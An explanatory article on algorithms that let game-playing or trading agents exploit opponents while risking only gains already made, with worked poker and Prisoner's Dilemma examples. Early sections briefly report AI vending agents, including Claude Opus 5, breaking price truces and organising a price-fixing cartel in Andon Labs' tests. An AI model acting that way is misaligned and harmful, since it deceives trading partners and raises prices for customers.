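# Limiting the trust an AI agent risks to the gains it has already made

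## What does it mean to risk only what has already been gained?

An agent that deals repeatedly with a party it does not know can limit its trust. It works out how much it could secure without the other side's goodwill, tracks how far its results so far exceed that amount, and risks only the excess. A betrayal can then wipe out its past gains but little or nothing else. Researchers first worked on the rule for programs that play competitive games such as poker, where an opponent who looks weak may be setting a trap. They later extended it to situations where both sides could benefit from cooperating.

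AI agents now face the problem in trade. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an AI model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Deliveries come late or fail, and the score is the money in the account at the end. Suppose the model finds a new supplier with good prices who wants payment up front. It can stay with a reliable but more expensive supplier, or it can pay the new one and may get cheap stock all year, or nothing. The model faces this choice again with every order, and by then it may have made some money from the new supplier's earlier deliveries.

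Other AI agents can break their agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in Andon Labs' tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 agreed to truces on prices and then broke 11 of them, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. The concern extends to real shopping. Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*, reported that a coalition of global banks believes agents that buy on a customer's behalf are getting ahead of consumer protections.

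### The game and its guaranteed value

In a repeated game, the same players play round after round with the same available actions and payoffs, and each can change tactics based on what has happened so far. A player can also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing its action at random with set probabilities, for instance cooperating with probability 1/5 and otherwise refusing.

In a zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors or two-player poker, whatever one side wins the other loses. The vending agent and its supplier are better placed than that, since honest trade can leave both ahead. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, call a game a social dilemma when joint cooperation brings the highest total payoff but the players have an incentive to deviate from it. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each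 side chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Roman and colleagues give it these payoffs, with the agent's own first in each cell:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| Agent defects | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The "partner" is simply the other party, friendly or not. (In a zero-sum game "opponent" is the better word.)

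The agent gets at least 1/4 if it defects, whatever the partner does, but may get 0 if it cooperates. Mixing the two does not raise the guaranteed payoff, because an agent that cooperates with probability p gets (1 − p)/4 on average from a partner who defects, and that is largest when p is zero. The highest average payoff that the agent can secure whatever the partner does is called the guaranteed value of the game, and here it is 1/4 per round. Papers in the field also call it the minimax value or the safety value, and in two-player zero-sum games the value of the game. Cooperating outright has a stake of 1/4, because the agent gives up a sure 1/4 and gets nothing if the partner defects.

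Always defecting carries no risk but earns little. Roman and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from reward, and had them play 100 rounds of this game, over which the guaranteed value adds up to 25. Two ordinary learners earned about 25 each, while two agents whose training had led them to expect cooperation in return for their own earned about 55 each. But when an agent of this cooperative type played against an adversary, it earned under 10 and the adversary earned 70.

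Pure caution has a drawback in zero-sum games too. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy is to choose at random, since nobody can beat a random player on average. But a random player also doesn't take advantage of its opponents' mistakes, and it finished 20th out of 25 in a computer tournament that McCracken and Bowling (2004) used as a testing ground in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*.

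### Four rounds of bookkeeping

Between always defecting and always cooperating lie all the mixed strategies, and the agent needs a measure of how dangerous each one is. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define the exploitability of a strategy as the guaranteed value minus what the strategy earns, on average, against the worst possible opponent. In this Prisoner's Dilemma the worst partner is one who defects, so cooperating with probability p has an exploitability of

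1/4 − (1 − p)/4 = p/4.

An agent that cooperates one time in five has an exploitability of 0.05. McCracken and Bowling introduced the term "epsilon-safe" for a strategy whose exploitability is at most epsilon. An agent that must stay 0.05-safe may therefore cooperate with any probability up to 1/5. Once epsilon reaches 0.25, every strategy in the game is epsilon-safe, including unconditional cooperation.

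The rule lets epsilon rise and fall with the agent's record. The agent's surplus is its expected payoffs so far minus what the guaranteed value would have given over the same rounds. If its expected payoffs after two rounds add up to 1.70, its surplus is 1.20, because it could have secured 0.50 by defecting twice. Its trust budget is the largest expected loss, relative to the guaranteed value, that it allows itself in the next round. Before the first round there is no surplus to draw on, so the designer may give the agent an initial allowance, say 0.05. After that,

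trust budget = initial allowance + surplus so far.

In every round, the agent may play any strategy whose exploitability is within the budget. Roman and colleagues call this budget "risk capital", and the comparison with investment is apt because the agent can put its gains back into the relationship. The rule only limits how much the agent may risk, and how much of the budget it uses depends on what it believes about its partner.

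Take an agent that always trusts as far as its budget permits, and a partner who cooperates twice, defects once and then cooperates again.

| Round | Trust budget | Chance that the agent cooperates | Partner's move | Agent's expected payoff | Surplus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1/5 | cooperates | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | cooperates | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1 | defects | 0 | 0.95 |
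| 4 | 1.00 | 1 | cooperates | 0.75 | 1.45 |

In round 1, the budget of 0.05 lets the agent cooperate with probability 1/5. The partner cooperates, so the agent's expected payoff is 1/5 × 3/4 + 4/5 × 1 = 0.95, which is 0.70 more than the guaranteed value. That gain covers nearly three full stakes, so the agent can cooperate with certainty in round 2. When the partner betrays it in round 3, the agent loses 0.25 and the budget drops from 1.25 to 1.00. The agent can keep cooperating because the remaining budget covers four more betrayals of the same size.

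Most of the gain in round 1 came at the partner's expense. The agent was four times as likely to defect as to cooperate, and the partner's expected payoff was 0.15, less than the 0.25 it could have secured by defecting. An agent with a small allowance mostly relies on its partner to take the risk of cooperating first.

If the partner had defected in round 1 instead, the agent's expected payoff would have been 0.20 and its surplus −0.05. Its trust budget would have been zero, which is called ruin. The agent would have defected from then on, and a partner who kept defecting would have gained nothing more from it.

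The 0.95 in the table is an average over the agent's random choice between cooperating and defecting. The agent actually received either 0.75 for cooperating or 1 for defecting. McCracken and Bowling also use averages: they credit the agent with the average payoff of its mixed strategy against the action its partner actually took. If the agent recorded its actual payoffs instead, then with a budget of 0.05 it might cooperate while its partner defected and have to record a loss of 0.25, five times what it had allowed itself. When it records averages, no single round can put it over budget.

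### What the rule promises

After any number of rounds, and against any partner, the agent's total expected payoff is at least the guaranteed value for those rounds minus the initial allowance. This is because the agent can lose at most its trust budget in any one round, so the budget never falls below zero. The budget is the allowance plus the surplus, so the surplus never falls below minus the allowance.

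The floor holds even if the partner in the table defects in every round from the third onward. An agent that keeps trusting as much as its budget allows will cooperate five times for nothing, and its budget will reach zero after round 7. Its expected payoffs add up to 0.95 + 0.75 = 1.70, which is 0.05 less than the 1.75 it would have secured by defecting in all seven rounds. This shortfall equals the allowance and stays at 0.05 for as long as the partner keeps defecting. The agent has therefore lost everything it gained from the relationship, plus only 0.05.

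An agent could instead ignore its record and cooperate with probability one in five in every round. It would be 0.05-safe each time, but against a partner who always defects, it would lose 0.05 per round, or 5 over 100 rounds, a fifth of everything it could have secured. Fixed per-round limits like this are still in use. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), which deals with two-player zero-sum games, defines its "safety budget" as a constant amount by which any strategy's worst-case value may fall below a reference strategy's. This limits the loss in each round separately, so the cap on the total loss grows with the number of rounds.

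The total loss is capped because the designer stops granting allowances. McCracken and Bowling proved that the worst-case total loss equals the sum of all the allowances granted. Their own algorithm adds a smaller allowance each round, whereas a single grant at the start gives the promise stated above. In zero-sum games, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, whose 2015 work Jeary and Turrini build on, granted no allowance at all, so the agent risks only what it has gained from its opponent's mistakes.

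The proof assumes that the agent knows the payoffs, can calculate the guaranteed value and sees what its partner did in each round, and that the rounds are separate from one another. A vending agent may not meet these conditions. McCracken and Bowling warn that their guarantee no longer holds when actions have effects beyond the immediate reward, and most actions in running a business have such effects. A delivery that fails this week, for example, means empty shelves next week and less cash for the order after that.

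Even where these conditions hold, the floor applies only to the agent's average result. In the earlier example, an agent with a budget of 0.05 cooperates with probability 1/5 and meets a defector. Four times out of five it defects too and loses nothing, and one time in five it cooperates and loses 0.25. Its average loss is 0.05, but it never loses exactly that amount in a single encounter. An owner who could not absorb a loss of 0.25 would have to limit the size of the stake itself.

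The promise also doesn't cover how the agent and its partner divide the gains from cooperation. Roman and colleagues concede that a selfish partner could push their agent into accepting less than its fair share, as long as the agent still gets more than the guaranteed value. Suppose that the agent always cooperates and the partner cooperates in only two rounds out of five. The agent then averages 0.30 per round and the partner 0.90, whereas each would average 0.75 if both always cooperated. The agent's surplus still grows by 0.05 per round, and its trust budget grows with it, so the budget never requires the agent to stop cooperating.

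Finally, the accounts contain only the agent's own payoffs, so they leave out harm to others. Two sellers who keep a price truce are cooperating in the sense of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their customers pay higher prices. Futurism reported that in the version of Andon Labs' test where several AI agents run competing machines at one location, Claude organised a price-fixing cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. A trust budget would not prevent this. If anything, it would make the cartel more stable, since each member could tolerate occasional undercutting without ending the truce.

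## How can an agent exploit a weak opponent without putting its guaranteed value at risk?

Programs that play against strangers usually rely on an opponent model, which predicts the next move from the earlier ones. The obvious way to use the model is to play the best response to it, the action that earns most if the prediction is right. McCracken and Bowling show the risk with fictitious play, which assumes that the opponent will keep choosing each action as often as it has so far. An opponent who knows that the agent works this way can calculate the agent's next move and beat it in every round. Better models help only up to a point, because a perfect model of an opponent who is also a perfect modeller would have to contain a model of itself. McCracken and Bowling therefore limit how far an agent may follow its model, instead of trying to improve the model.

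### Safe Policy Selection

Their algorithm, Safe Policy Selection (SPS), works with any opponent model. In each round t the agent does four things:

1. Among all epsilon-safe strategies, it picks the one that its model rates highest.
2. It draws an action at random from that strategy and plays it.
3. It updates the model with the opponent's action.
4. It updates epsilon:

next epsilon = epsilon + f(t + 1) + (expected payoff in round t − guaranteed value).

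Epsilon is the agent's trust budget, and f is an allowance that the agent receives every round and that shrinks over time. The first budget is f(1). McCracken and Bowling chose f(t) = β/t, where β is the most the agent can lose in one round relative to the guaranteed value. In rock-paper-scissors, a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so the guaranteed value is 0 and β is 1. The allowances are therefore 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

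Suppose the model predicts Scissors. The first budget of 1 permits any strategy, so the agent plays Rock. The opponent plays Paper, the agent loses 1, and its budget drops to zero before the next allowance raises it to 1/2. If the model predicts Scissors again, the agent can no longer play Rock with certainty. Its best strategy within the budget is to play Rock with probability 3/4 and Scissors with probability 1/4. This mixture loses 1/2 on average against Paper, because Scissors sometimes wins, and earns 3/4 on average if the prediction is right. An agent that instead followed its model half the time and played at random otherwise would also risk losing 1/2 on average, but would earn only 1/2 when the model was right.

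The most that a hostile opponent can take from an SPS agent is the sum of its allowances. Over T rounds that is

f(1) + f(2) + … + f(T) = β(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) ≈ β(ln T + 0.58).

In rock-paper-scissors, this comes to about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds and 14.4 over a million. The total has no upper bound, but it grows so slowly that the average loss per round approaches zero, falling from 0.0075 after 1,000 rounds to 0.000014 after a million. McCracken and Bowling prove that, in the limit, the agent earns on average at least the guaranteed value per round. Jeary and Turrini, who are interested in matches of a fixed length, consider this the algorithm's main theoretical drawback.

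The total allowance is unlimited because of the choice of f. If the allowance halved every round, it would still meet McCracken and Bowling's conditions on f, but the total would never exceed 2β. An agent that misjudged its opponent early on would then have almost nothing left for a second attempt. With β/t, the later allowances are small, but an agent that saves them for long enough can always build up another full stake.

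### What the insurance costs

McCracken and Bowling tested whether this guarantee stops good players from winning, using the programs from the first International RoShamBo (rock-paper-scissors) Programming Competition. There were 24 opponent modellers and one player that chose at random. For each experiment, they ran 50 tournaments in which every program played 1,000 games against each of the others. They applied SPS to one modeller at a time and left its rivals unchanged.

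Fifteen of the 24 modellers scored significantly more with SPS, at 99% confidence. Four scored less, but not significantly. All 24 finished above zero with SPS, including five that had lost points overall without it. The table shows the total scores of four of them against all opponents. The last column is for Hedge, a rival method.

| Player and original rank | Alone | With SPS | With Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
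| Iocaine Powder (1st) | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| RussRocker4 (11th) | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| Inocencio (23rd) | −3,546 | 1,177 | 1,148 |
| Peterbot (25th) | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

The improvement came from matches that the players used to lose. RussRocker4 on its own lost to the two strongest programs by 519 and 530 points. With SPS it lost by 14 and 6, while its wins against weak players hardly changed. Across all players, matches that had been defeats ended on average 3.7 points below zero, well within the theoretical limit of 7.5. (RussRocker4's 14 is over the limit, presumably through bad luck, since the limit applies to expected payoffs.)

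SPS also reduced players' winnings in matches they were already winning, by about 4.5 points on average. Much of that came from two odd results. Knucklehead, for instance, won 803 points from Peterbot on its own but only 279 with SPS. McCracken and Bowling suggest that in cases like this even a slight change in one program's play can trigger a different style in the other. Without the two outliers, the average reduction was 2.5 points over 1,000 games. McCracken and Bowling compare the reduction to an insurance premium. It was small, but none of the programs had been written to play against SPS. A hostile opponent could not push the agent's loss beyond the limit, but it might keep the agent from winning much.

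Hedge is a no-regret algorithm. It shifts probability towards whichever of its options has earned more so far, and here the options were to follow the modeller or to play at random. Its theoretical guarantee is stronger, because in the long run it does about as well as the better of the two, whereas an SPS agent may do worse than its modeller. But Hedge significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger players. McCracken and Bowling point out that no-regret algorithms can only switch between the strategies they are given, while SPS can use any strategy within its limit, such as the mixture of Rock and Scissors above.

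### Gifts

In a repeated game, an agent can exploit a weak opponent without any allowance for falling below the guaranteed value, because it can cover the risk of one round with what it has gained in earlier ones. Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* presented a poker program that combined a precomputed equilibrium strategy with the opponent's observed habits and then played the best response, with no limit on its losses. According to Jeary and Turrini, that paper conjectured that nobody could exploit opponents without endangering the guaranteed value. This is true only within a single round, where any strategy outside the safe set can lose to some opponent.

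The same two researchers disproved it in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015), first presented in 2012. The paper develops several algorithms that keep the guaranteed value intact in a match of any length. The most direct, Risk What You've Won in Expectation (RWYWE), follows the same steps as SPS but sets every allowance to zero. The budget therefore starts empty, and the agent must play safely until its opponent makes a mistake that gives the agent more than the guaranteed value. Ganzfried and Sandholm call such a mistake a gift.

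The exact condition depends on equilibrium strategies, which in a two-player zero-sum game are the strategies that secure the guaranteed value. Jeary and Turrini say the opponent is playing a gift strategy if the agent has an equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's play is not a best response. Against an equilibrium strategy, a best response holds the agent to exactly the guaranteed value, and any worse response gives the agent more.

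Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because random play, the only safe strategy, averages zero against every opponent, including one who always plays Rock. Every reply to random play is therefore a best response, so the agent's surplus stays at zero and under RWYWE it never deviates. Even after 500 Rocks in a row, it still plays at random. Switching to Paper would be unsafe because the opponent may have been playing Rock to lure the agent into that switch, and the agent has no surplus to cover the loss.

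Suppose the opponent now has a fourth action, a dud, which loses 1 point to whatever the agent plays. The guaranteed value is still zero, because a sensible opponent never uses the dud. If the opponent uses it in the first round, while the agent is playing at random, the agent's surplus rises to 1, which is enough for one risky round. If the agent's model then predicts Scissors, the agent can play Rock with certainty. If the opponent does play Scissors, the surplus grows to 2 and the agent can take the same risk twice more. If the opponent plays Paper instead, the surplus falls back to zero and the agent returns to random play. The agent has then lost the point it gained from the dud, but its total of zero is still what it could have guaranteed itself over two rounds.

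### Mistakes that are not gifts

Kuhn poker, a miniature version of poker that researchers use for testing, is a more natural example. The deck consists of a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and there is a single round of betting with a bet of one chip. The player who acts first is at a disadvantage and can guarantee only −1/18 of a chip per hand on average, so a safe strategy for that player is one that loses no more than that.

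Suppose the agent acts first, and its opponent always calls a bet when holding the jack. The jack is the lowest card, so calling loses an extra chip. One equilibrium strategy for the agent is to bet always with the king, never with the queen, and one time in three with the jack. The agent holds the king and the opponent the jack in one deal out of six, so the mistake earns the agent an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand. If the opponent makes no other mistakes, the agent's average result rises from −1/18 to 1/9 of a chip per hand.

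An equilibrium player gains nothing, however, from an opponent who bluffs too often. Betting with the jack every time the agent checks (declines to bet) is bad play, and a best response to it would gain 2/9 of a chip per hand over the guaranteed value, which is more than the opponent loses through the reckless calls. But an equilibrium player folds and calls in the proportions that make bluffing and not bluffing equally good for the opponent, so the opponent loses nothing by doing either too often.

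To profit from the bluffs, the agent has to deviate from equilibrium. It can do so by never betting first, calling every bet with a queen or king, and folding the jack. Against the worst possible opponent, this strategy earns 1/9 of a chip per hand less than the guaranteed value, so the agent risks that much each time it tries it. An agent with an empty budget can't take that risk, even if it clearly sees the bluffs. If the same opponent also occasionally makes a bad call with the jack, the agent's gains from those calls add to its budget, and it can risk them on its first attempts to punish the bluffing.

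The main limitation of relying on gifts is that the agent can exploit an opponent's subtler mistakes only if the opponent also makes cruder ones. In poker, a fold also leaves the opponent's card hidden, so the agent cannot always tell what the opponent's action was worth. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* treats the hidden card as censored information. Gifts are easier to get in a social dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who cooperates while the agent defects raises the agent's surplus by 3/4.

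### Why the guarantee holds

RWYWE has a floor for the same reason as the agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with no initial allowance the floor is the full guaranteed value. In symbols, let v be the guaranteed value, k(t) the budget before round t, and u(t) the expected payoff of the agent's strategy in round t against the action that the opponent actually chose. The rule is

k(1) = 0, and k(t + 1) = k(t) + u(t) − v.

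No permitted strategy has an exploitability above k(t), so u(t) is at least v − k(t) and the budget never becomes negative. After T rounds,

k(T + 1) = u(1) + … + u(T) − Tv ≥ 0,

so the expected payoffs add up to at least T times the guaranteed value.

This argument does not depend on the opponent model, so an agent with a bad model can lose its profits but cannot fall below the floor. The guarantee holds even if the opponent has read the agent's code and knows its next prediction, as long as the opponent cannot see the agent's random draw before moving.

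The limit on each round's risk also can't be any looser. If an agent ever used a strategy that could lose more than its surplus, a well-informed opponent could wait for that round, give the worst possible reply, and play its own equilibrium strategy for the rest of the match. Equilibrium play holds the agent to no more than the guaranteed value in each later round, so the agent would never make up the shortfall.

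### Lucky wins

The words "in expectation" in the algorithm's name are essential. Risk What You've Won, a seemingly more natural rule that lets the agent stake the points it has actually won, is unsafe, and rock-paper-scissors shows why.

In a match of two rounds, the agent starts with an empty budget and plays at random. It wins a third of the time, loses a third and draws a third. If it loses or draws, it has nothing to stake and plays at random again, for an average of zero. If it wins, it believes that it has a point to risk and follows its model in the second round, say by playing Rock. An opponent who understands the agent replies with Paper and takes the point back. The agent's expected total over the two rounds is

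0 + (1/3 × −1) + (2/3 × 0) = −1/3,

which is below the guaranteed value of zero. The point that it won in the first round was luck, and on average an equally unlucky loss balances it. When the agent stakes its lucky points and loses them, nothing cancels the unlucky losses that remain. Over 1,000 rounds, an opponent who always punishes the agent when it is ahead can expect to win about 20 points, and that number grows with the square root of the length of the match.

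RWYWE avoids the problem because it doesn't count gains that come from the agent's own luck. The agent was playing at random, so its expected payoff against any of the three actions was zero, and the budget stays at zero whether it won or lost. But when the opponent plays the dud, the agent wins whichever action it draws, so RWYWE adds the point to the budget.

For the same reason, an owner can't check the budget by looking at the account balance. The budget can be zero when the agent is ahead on points and above zero when it is behind.

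### Waiting before exploiting

RWYWE risks whatever it has gained so far as soon as doing so looks profitable under its model. Ganzfried and Sandholm also designed two algorithms that wait longer before risking their gains.

Each round, Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible (BEFEWP) calculates the best response to its model of the opponent and the most that strategy could lose. If that loss is within the budget, it plays the best response. Otherwise it plays the equilibrium strategy that does best against the model. The choice of equilibrium can matter a lot. In Kuhn poker, one of the first player's equilibrium strategies never bets, so an agent that played it would gain nothing from an opponent who calls too often with the jack.

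Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation (BEFFE) waits even longer, switching to the best response only when its surplus could cover the worst outcome in every remaining round. This gives it more time to study its opponent, and it never has to switch back as long as the risk per round stays the same.

We can compare the three in the earlier game with the dud, except that the opponent now loses only half a point by playing it. The match has six rounds, and the agent's model predicts Scissors every time, so the best response is Rock, which puts a full point at risk. The table shows the agent's total expected payoff against three opponents.

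| Opponent's play | RWYWE | BEFEWP | BEFFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dud once, then Scissors five times | 5.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dud twice, then Scissors four times | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Dud twice, then Paper four times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against the first opponent, RWYWE immediately risks its half point by mixing Rock and Scissors three to one. This earns 3/4 in the second round, and the agent can play only Rock from then on. The other two algorithms never gain enough to risk a full best response, so their half point goes unused. The second opponent makes two gifts, which lets BEFEWP catch up with RWYWE. BEFFE has one point with four rounds left, which isn't enough for it to start exploiting the opponent until the last round, so it plays at random until then. Against the third opponent, the model is wrong, and all three algorithms lose what they had gained but no more.

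These figures make RWYWE look better than it is, because the model is right from the start in the first two cases. If the agent had needed several rounds to learn its opponent's habits, RWYWE might have lost its half point by acting on a poor guess. All three algorithms give the same guarantee, but they differ in how soon they act on the model. The right choice depends on how quickly the model becomes reliable and how many rounds are left to use it.

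Jeary and Turrini adapted the three algorithms for agents that have only an approximate equilibrium to fall back on, as in full-sized poker. Their version of BEFEWP uses the same test but measures the gifts and the risk against the value the agent's own fallback strategy can guarantee.

### Paying a little to get started

An agent that waits for gifts risks nothing, but in a game like plain rock-paper-scissors it will never receive any. SPS can start exploiting the opponent without them, but the amount it risks grows with the length of the match. Giving the agent a single small allowance to risk is a compromise between the two, and even a very small allowance can be enough against a predictable opponent.

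Suppose an agent playing plain rock-paper-scissors has an initial budget of 0.05 and its model predicts Scissors. It can shift its probabilities slightly, to 0.383 for Rock, 0.333 for Scissors and 0.283 for Paper. If the prediction is right, the agent gains 0.10 in expectation and its budget triples to 0.15. A second correct prediction triples the budget again to 0.45, and a third brings it to 1.175. From the fourth round, the agent can play Rock with certainty and win a full point per round while the opponent keeps playing Scissors, having risked at most the initial 0.05.

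The agent could still lose its whole budget at the start, though. If the opponent had played Rock or Paper in the first round, the agent would have lost 0.05 and emptied its budget for good. Against an opponent choosing at random, an agent that staked its whole budget at once would have a two-in-three chance of losing it in the first round. To make a fixed budget last until its model of the opponent becomes reliable, the agent has to use it more slowly.

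Ordinary no-regret algorithms can win an amount proportional to the number of rounds T when the opponent plays badly, but they risk losing an amount proportional to the square root of T. Over 10,000 rounds, that means risking on the order of 100 units for a possible gain on the order of 10,000. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) shows that a player can cap the risk at a constant, however long the match lasts, and still win in proportion to T. If the agent can see after each round what each of its actions would have earned, a 2008 scheme called Phased Aggression already does this. It starts close to the safe strategy and gives the learning algorithm more weight in stages as that algorithm performs well.

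The problem becomes much harder when the agent sees only the payoff of the action it chose. Tor Lattimore showed in 2015 that under this restriction, no algorithm can keep its loss relative to one particular action below a constant and still compete with all the other actions. *Best of Both Worlds* avoids this result by comparing the agent with a suitable mixed strategy instead of a single action. The restriction usually applies to an agent in a new market, which learns what its own deal brought in but not what the deals it turned down would have brought in.

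Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's strict rule, the agent gives up a lot of possible gain to keep its guaranteed value entirely safe. If the owner can accept a small loss that is fixed in advance, the agent can also exploit opponents who never make a gift.

### Weaker promises

Other methods control risk without tracking past gains. In a restricted Nash response, which Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007, the agent prepares for an opponent who must follow the model's prediction with probability p and may otherwise play any strategy. If p is zero, the agent plays an equilibrium strategy, and if p is one, it plays the best response to the model. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) builds on this idea with an agent that chooses p from a range of values and stays within a set exploitability budget.

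In rock-paper-scissors, the setting p determines how much the agent risks on its model of the opponent. If the model predicts Scissors, the agent keeps playing at random as long as p is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3, it plays Rock two times out of three and Scissors otherwise, which exposes it to an average loss of 1/3 per round. Above 2/3, it always plays Rock and risks a full point. This calculation shows how much risk a given degree of confidence justifies, but not whether the agent can bear the loss. An agent that keeps p at 1/2 can lose an average of 1/3 in every round to an opponent who understands how it plays.

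In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, Wang, Boularias and colleagues give a statistical guarantee. Their method keeps a set of strategies that contains the opponent's actual strategy with high probability, which keeps the agent's expected payoff above the guaranteed value with high probability. The agent needs no gifts and could exploit a player who always chooses Rock. But its safety depends on its inferences about the opponent, which an opponent setting a trap would try to manipulate. With RWYWE, an opponent can lure the agent into risking only points that the opponent has already given up.

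Some recent work tests an agent's safety instead of guaranteeing it. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents a poker agent that learns to exploit weak play, and checks its soundness by playing it against an equilibrium strategy. In Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game, the agent came close to breaking even. This suggests the agent is generally competent, but it is a poor test of safety. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays Rock also breaks even against an equilibrium strategy, yet an opponent who notices the pattern can beat it every time by playing Paper.

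## Does the guarantee survive hidden information and imperfect calculation?

To follow Risk What You've Won in Expectation, an agent needs to know the guaranteed value of the game, the most its own strategy could lose, and what the opponent's action was worth. Anyone can work these out by hand in rock-paper-scissors. In poker, the worth of an action depends on a card the agent may never see, and full-sized games are too large to solve exactly. The agent's model of the opponent may also be wrong. This doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as the agent's other calculations are exact, but it matters a great deal for methods that rely on the model for safety as well as profit.

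### Counting gifts when cards are hidden

After a hand of poker, the agent knows what its opponent did with one card in one situation. It doesn't know what the opponent would have done with the other cards, so it can't calculate how its strategy was doing against the opponent's strategy as a whole. Ganzfried and Sandholm's solution, which Jeary and Turrini adapt, is to assume the worst about everything the agent did not see. After each hand, the agent does the following:

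1. It notes the opponent's card and actions.
2. Among all the strategies that take those actions with that card, it finds the one that would do the most damage to the strategy σ that the agent has just played. This is a best response to σ under a constraint, and we can call it τ.
3. It updates its trust budget: next budget = budget + u(σ, τ) − v, where u(σ, τ) is the agent's expected payoff against τ and v is the guaranteed value.

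The opponent's actual plan for the hand is one of the strategies the agent considers in step 2, so it can't have been worse for the agent than τ. So, on average, the budget never exceeds the agent's true surplus.

For example, suppose an agent playing Kuhn poker always bets with the king, never with the queen and one time in three with the jack. In one hand, it bets with the king, and the opponent calls and shows the jack. Here τ calls with the jack but otherwise makes no mistakes. Against τ, the agent would average 1/6 of a chip per hand more than the guaranteed value, so its budget rises by 1/6.

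An opponent who always makes this call gives away 1/6 of a chip per hand. But the agent sees the mistake in only one deal out of six and credits itself with nothing in the other five, so its credits average 1/36 of a chip per hand, a sixth of what it actually gains.

Pessimism costs even more once the agent starts to exploit. Suppose it has switched to the strategy that punishes an opponent who always bluffs with the jack, which gains 2/9 of a chip per hand if the opponent keeps bluffing and risks 1/9. In one hand out of three, the opponent holds the jack, the agent sees the bluff, and the budget rises by 2/9. In the other two, the agent sees nothing wrong with the opponent's play. It has to assume that this opponent would not have bluffed, so the budget falls by 1/9. The average change is

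1/3 × 2/9 − 2/3 × 1/9 = 0.

The agent is winning steadily, but its budget isn't growing on average. If it started with a budget of exactly 1/9, that budget would be empty after the first hand two times out of three.

All this assumes that the agent sees the opponent's card after every hand, as it does in Jeary and Turrini's algorithms. In ordinary poker, a fold hides the card, so the agent has to repeat the calculation for every card the opponent could have held and use the lowest result. For example, an opponent who always folds the king to a bet also gives away 1/6 of a chip per hand, because in one hand out of 18 it loses one chip instead of winning two. But when the agent bluffs with the jack and the opponent folds, the hidden card could also have been the queen, and folding a queen loses nothing against this agent. The agent therefore can't count any gain from these folds, no matter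 how often the opponent folds a king.

Hidden cards distort the opponent model too. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* gives the example of an opponent who faces a bet and either folds or calls. If the agent estimates the opponent's habits with each card from only the hands that reach a showdown, it concludes that the opponent never folds, and more hands make it more certain of this wrong conclusion. Two opponents can also fold equally often overall while one folds mostly weak hands and the other mostly strong ones, and the agent should respond to them differently.

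The paper's remedy is for the agent to play some hands as probes, staying in until the showdown unless the opponent folds. If the opponent reaches a decision holding a king in 1/3 of all hands, and the agent sees that king at a showdown in 1/4, the opponent must have folded it in the remaining 1/12. The agent keeps each probe's worst-case loss within a fixed limit.

Seeing the opponent's cards helps the agent, but collecting enough of this information takes many hands. In one test, an opponent's public actions matched those of a normal player, but it folded particular cards at different rates. From the public actions alone, the agent could not guarantee more than −0.065 chips per hand against every opponent that fitted the data, no matter how many hands it played. With revealed cards, it could guarantee 0.684 after 100,000 hands and 0.794 after 10 million, out of a possible 0.815. These estimates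 also require the opponent's habits to stay the same, but the limit on losses holds even if they change.

### When the default strategy has holes of its own

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. Programs for games of this size usually solve a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes, then translate the solution back to the full game. The resulting strategy is strong but not an exact equilibrium. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule, an agent with an empty budget may play only exact equilibrium strategies, so an agent without one can't start using the rule.

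Jeary and Turrini's answer is prime-safety. The agent takes whatever default strategy it has and calculates v′, the default's average payoff against the worst possible opponent. It then keeps its accounts as before but with v′ in place of v. If the default has an exploitability of e, then v′ = v − e, and the update becomes

next budget = budget + (expected payoff − v) + e.

The agent receives the same allowance, e, in every round, whereas the allowances in McCracken and Bowling's algorithm shrink over time. After T rounds, the agent may therefore be eT below what an equilibrium player could have secured. Jeary and Turrini point out that an agent that only played its default would be exposed to the same loss, so their guarantee is that trying to exploit the opponent doesn't make the worst case any worse.

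The researchers tested the idea on enlarged versions of Kuhn poker. In one version, players had four bet sizes, and some agents used defaults from a simpler game with fewer sizes. Each agent played 1,000 hands against each type of opponent, and the researchers repeated this 40,000 times. The table shows average results in chips per hand for a nearly exact default and for a crude one from a game with a single bet size, with and without the prime-safe version of Risk What You've Won in Expectation.

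| Opponent | Nearly exact default | With exploitation | Crude default | With exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.239 | 0.583 | 0.432 | 0.662 |
| Equilibrium with errors | −0.027 | −0.010 | −0.042 | −0.007 |
| Random for 100 hands, then best response | −0.018 | 0.002 | −0.223 | −0.155 |
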